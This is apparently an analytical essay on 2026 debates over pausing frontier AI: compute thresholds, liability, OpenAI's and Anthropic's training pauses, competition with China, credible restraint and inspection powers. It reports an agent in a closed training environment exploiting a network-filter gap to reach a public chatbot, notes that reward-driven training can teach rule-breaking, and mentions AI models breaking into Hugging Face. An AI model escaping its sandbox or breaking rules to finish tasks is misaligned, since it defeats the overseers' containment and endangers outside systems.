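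But the threshold would have to fall as training methods improved. If it started at 10^26 and fell threefold a year, it would reach the small company's project in about 12 years. If it fell tenfold a year, it would get there in less than six. Sacks's objection would grow stronger over time. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates worry about small models because people can download them and remove their safeguards. A threshold high enough to spare small companies would miss some of that danger.

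Liability requires no inspectors, but it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. It also leaves each company to decide alone whether to slow down, and few will do so for long if their rivals don't. Amodei replies that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in whether governments slow frontier AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and insists that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doesn't think the industry should set its own pace. His argument supports having legislators write the rules, and it doesn't settle whether Amodei's proposals are good.

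Politicians were not eager to take Dario Amodei's advice. Curi (2026) writes in *Washington's message to AI execs* that by October lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI's leaders as a political liability. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals got a "chilly" reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

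### Training runs that companies paused

AI companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026. The main first-hand account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. It attributes the slowdown to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet OpenAI's own definition of a critical cybersecurity capability.

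OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model is rewarded for completing tasks, so it can learn to break rules that stand in the way. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold afterwards, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. Liu (刘, 2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI estimated the extra checks would add about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

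A month later, on 20 September, an agent in a closed training environment exploited a gap in its network filters to reach a public chatbot. The new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had halted training and some testing of its newest models, and that it would not restart the run in which the escape happened. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a report in the newspaper Beijing Business Today, adds that ChatGPT and the company's other public services kept working as usual.

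Anthropic went further in one respect, postponing the first stage of training its next model from November to January. It said it would wait longer if its security was not ready. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that staff had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

These decisions count against the claim that competition makes all restraint impossible. OpenAI paused when investors were already disappointed by its growth, and Anthropic delayed its next model in the month it went public. But both companies chose when to stop and could choose when to resume, and neither stopped serving customers. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to launch new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones.

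Outsiders also can't easily tell why a company has paused. Liu reports that some readers suspected marketing and others wondered whether companies might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Companies can't settle these doubts with their own announcements, but an independent evaluator with access to the training records could.

### Whether China would go on

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its best Chinese rival, and a 60-day wait for each model shortens its lead by the full 60 days. If the Chinese company doesn't wait, the lead disappears after about three models. With 90-day waits, it disappears after two.

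This calculation overstates how independent Chinese companies are from American ones. They learn from American research and can train on the answers of American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them somewhat too. They also need advanced chips, most of which are in American data centres. The United States therefore has some room to slow down alone, but probably only for months, and that room would shrink as Chinese companies improved their own chips and methods.

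A longer halt would need China's agreement, and Barnett thinks a deal between the American and Chinese governments could work because each could bring in its allies. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Amodei also wants talks with China and welcomes White House steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents, but he wants to keep export controls on chips. Chinese officials may see that combination as an offer to stop while America is ahead, much as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan of 1946.

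### Making a promise of restraint believable

Rivals might fear what a country will do with powerful AI as much as the AI itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure them. They use "restraint" to mean not using AI to threaten another country's survival, so a restrained United States might still build the most powerful AI in the world. They worry that a government expecting such a threat might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

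A public promise can reassure a rival because breaking it would damage the promiser's reputation. Patell and Guest see two difficulties. First, powerful AI could make today's penalties trivial. A country that pledged to forfeit $100 billion if it broke its word could easily afford to pay after an enormous AI-driven boom. Second, intentions can change. A president who promises sincerely may be succeeded by one who doesn't intend to keep the promise, or may have a change of mind after years of unrivalled power.

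They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make the feared attack very difficult or impossible. Barnett's last resort for verification is similar. If governments couldn't trust any monitoring of how their rivals used AI chips, each could switch off its own chips and let the other side's inspectors confirm it. This would prevent the chips from being used to train a secret model, even under a new president, but it would be an expensive way to build trust because the chips couldn't be used for anything else either.

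Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the rival is uncertain. A rival government might see a 50% chance that AI can give any country overwhelming power, a 30% chance that, if so, the United States would get that power first, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy its rivals. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 6%. If the government would risk a war only above 5%, the United States wouldn't need to convince it of anything with certainty, because reducing the last figure from 40% to 30% would bring the total down to 4.5%.

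No government calculates this precisely, and a frightened one might start with much higher numbers. Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough if a rival were certain America was about to gain overwhelming power. Still, their reasoning also applies to an agreement on training limits. Inspections can show that a country is complying now, but its rival also has to believe that the country won't use its existing lead or race ahead once the agreement ends.

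### The power that inspectors would need

Even a successful halt could be dangerous if it gave governments too much control. Barnett's plan would involve permanent monitoring of data centres and leading researchers, and he says enforcement might require military force in extreme cases. A government with those powers could use them against its critics or against competitors of companies it favours. If it exempted its own military from the halt, it could end up with the only advanced AI in the country.

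How serious this is depends on how many chips a dangerous training run needs. While the number is in the tens of thousands, inspectors mostly need to watch a few very large companies, which is no more intrusive than inspecting nuclear power stations. If it falls to ten, they might have to search universities and offices. Barnett treats the falling number as a reason to act soon. Someone worried about state power could reply that a halt that starts with a few companies will need wider surveillance every year to stay effective, and that governments rarely give up such powers willingly.

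Both are right about the direction, which is why limits on research matter so much to the plan. If those limits worked, the threshold could stay high and inspections could stay narrow. But of all the plan's parts, they conflict most with academic freedom, and they are among the hardest to enforce.

### Preparing society instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer an alternative in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is usually much slower than new models appear. They urge governments to reform institutions, and call societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and mistakes, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Examples include repairing software quickly and keeping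 backup ways to run a hospital when its computers fail.

Figures on AI at work support their point about pace. Most American employees didn't use AI every day in the same year that it proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations. Resilience also has practical advantages. It doesn't require an agreement with China or inspectors in data centres, and a hospital that repairs its software is safer whether the attacker uses a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI at all.

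The argument is weaker for harms that don't depend on slow institutions. The models that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any company to reorganise around them. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. A break-in is easy to verify, because the attacker knows at once whether it has worked. But defenders often have to wait for a budget, a contractor or a quiet weekend before they can install a fix.

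Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence will find resilience inadequate, because fixing software would not protect a society from a system able to outwit all its defenders. Even people who don't expect superintelligence can still see some use in a modest speed limit. A sixty-day wait between completing a new model and using it to build the next would also give time to fix the software flaws the new model had found.
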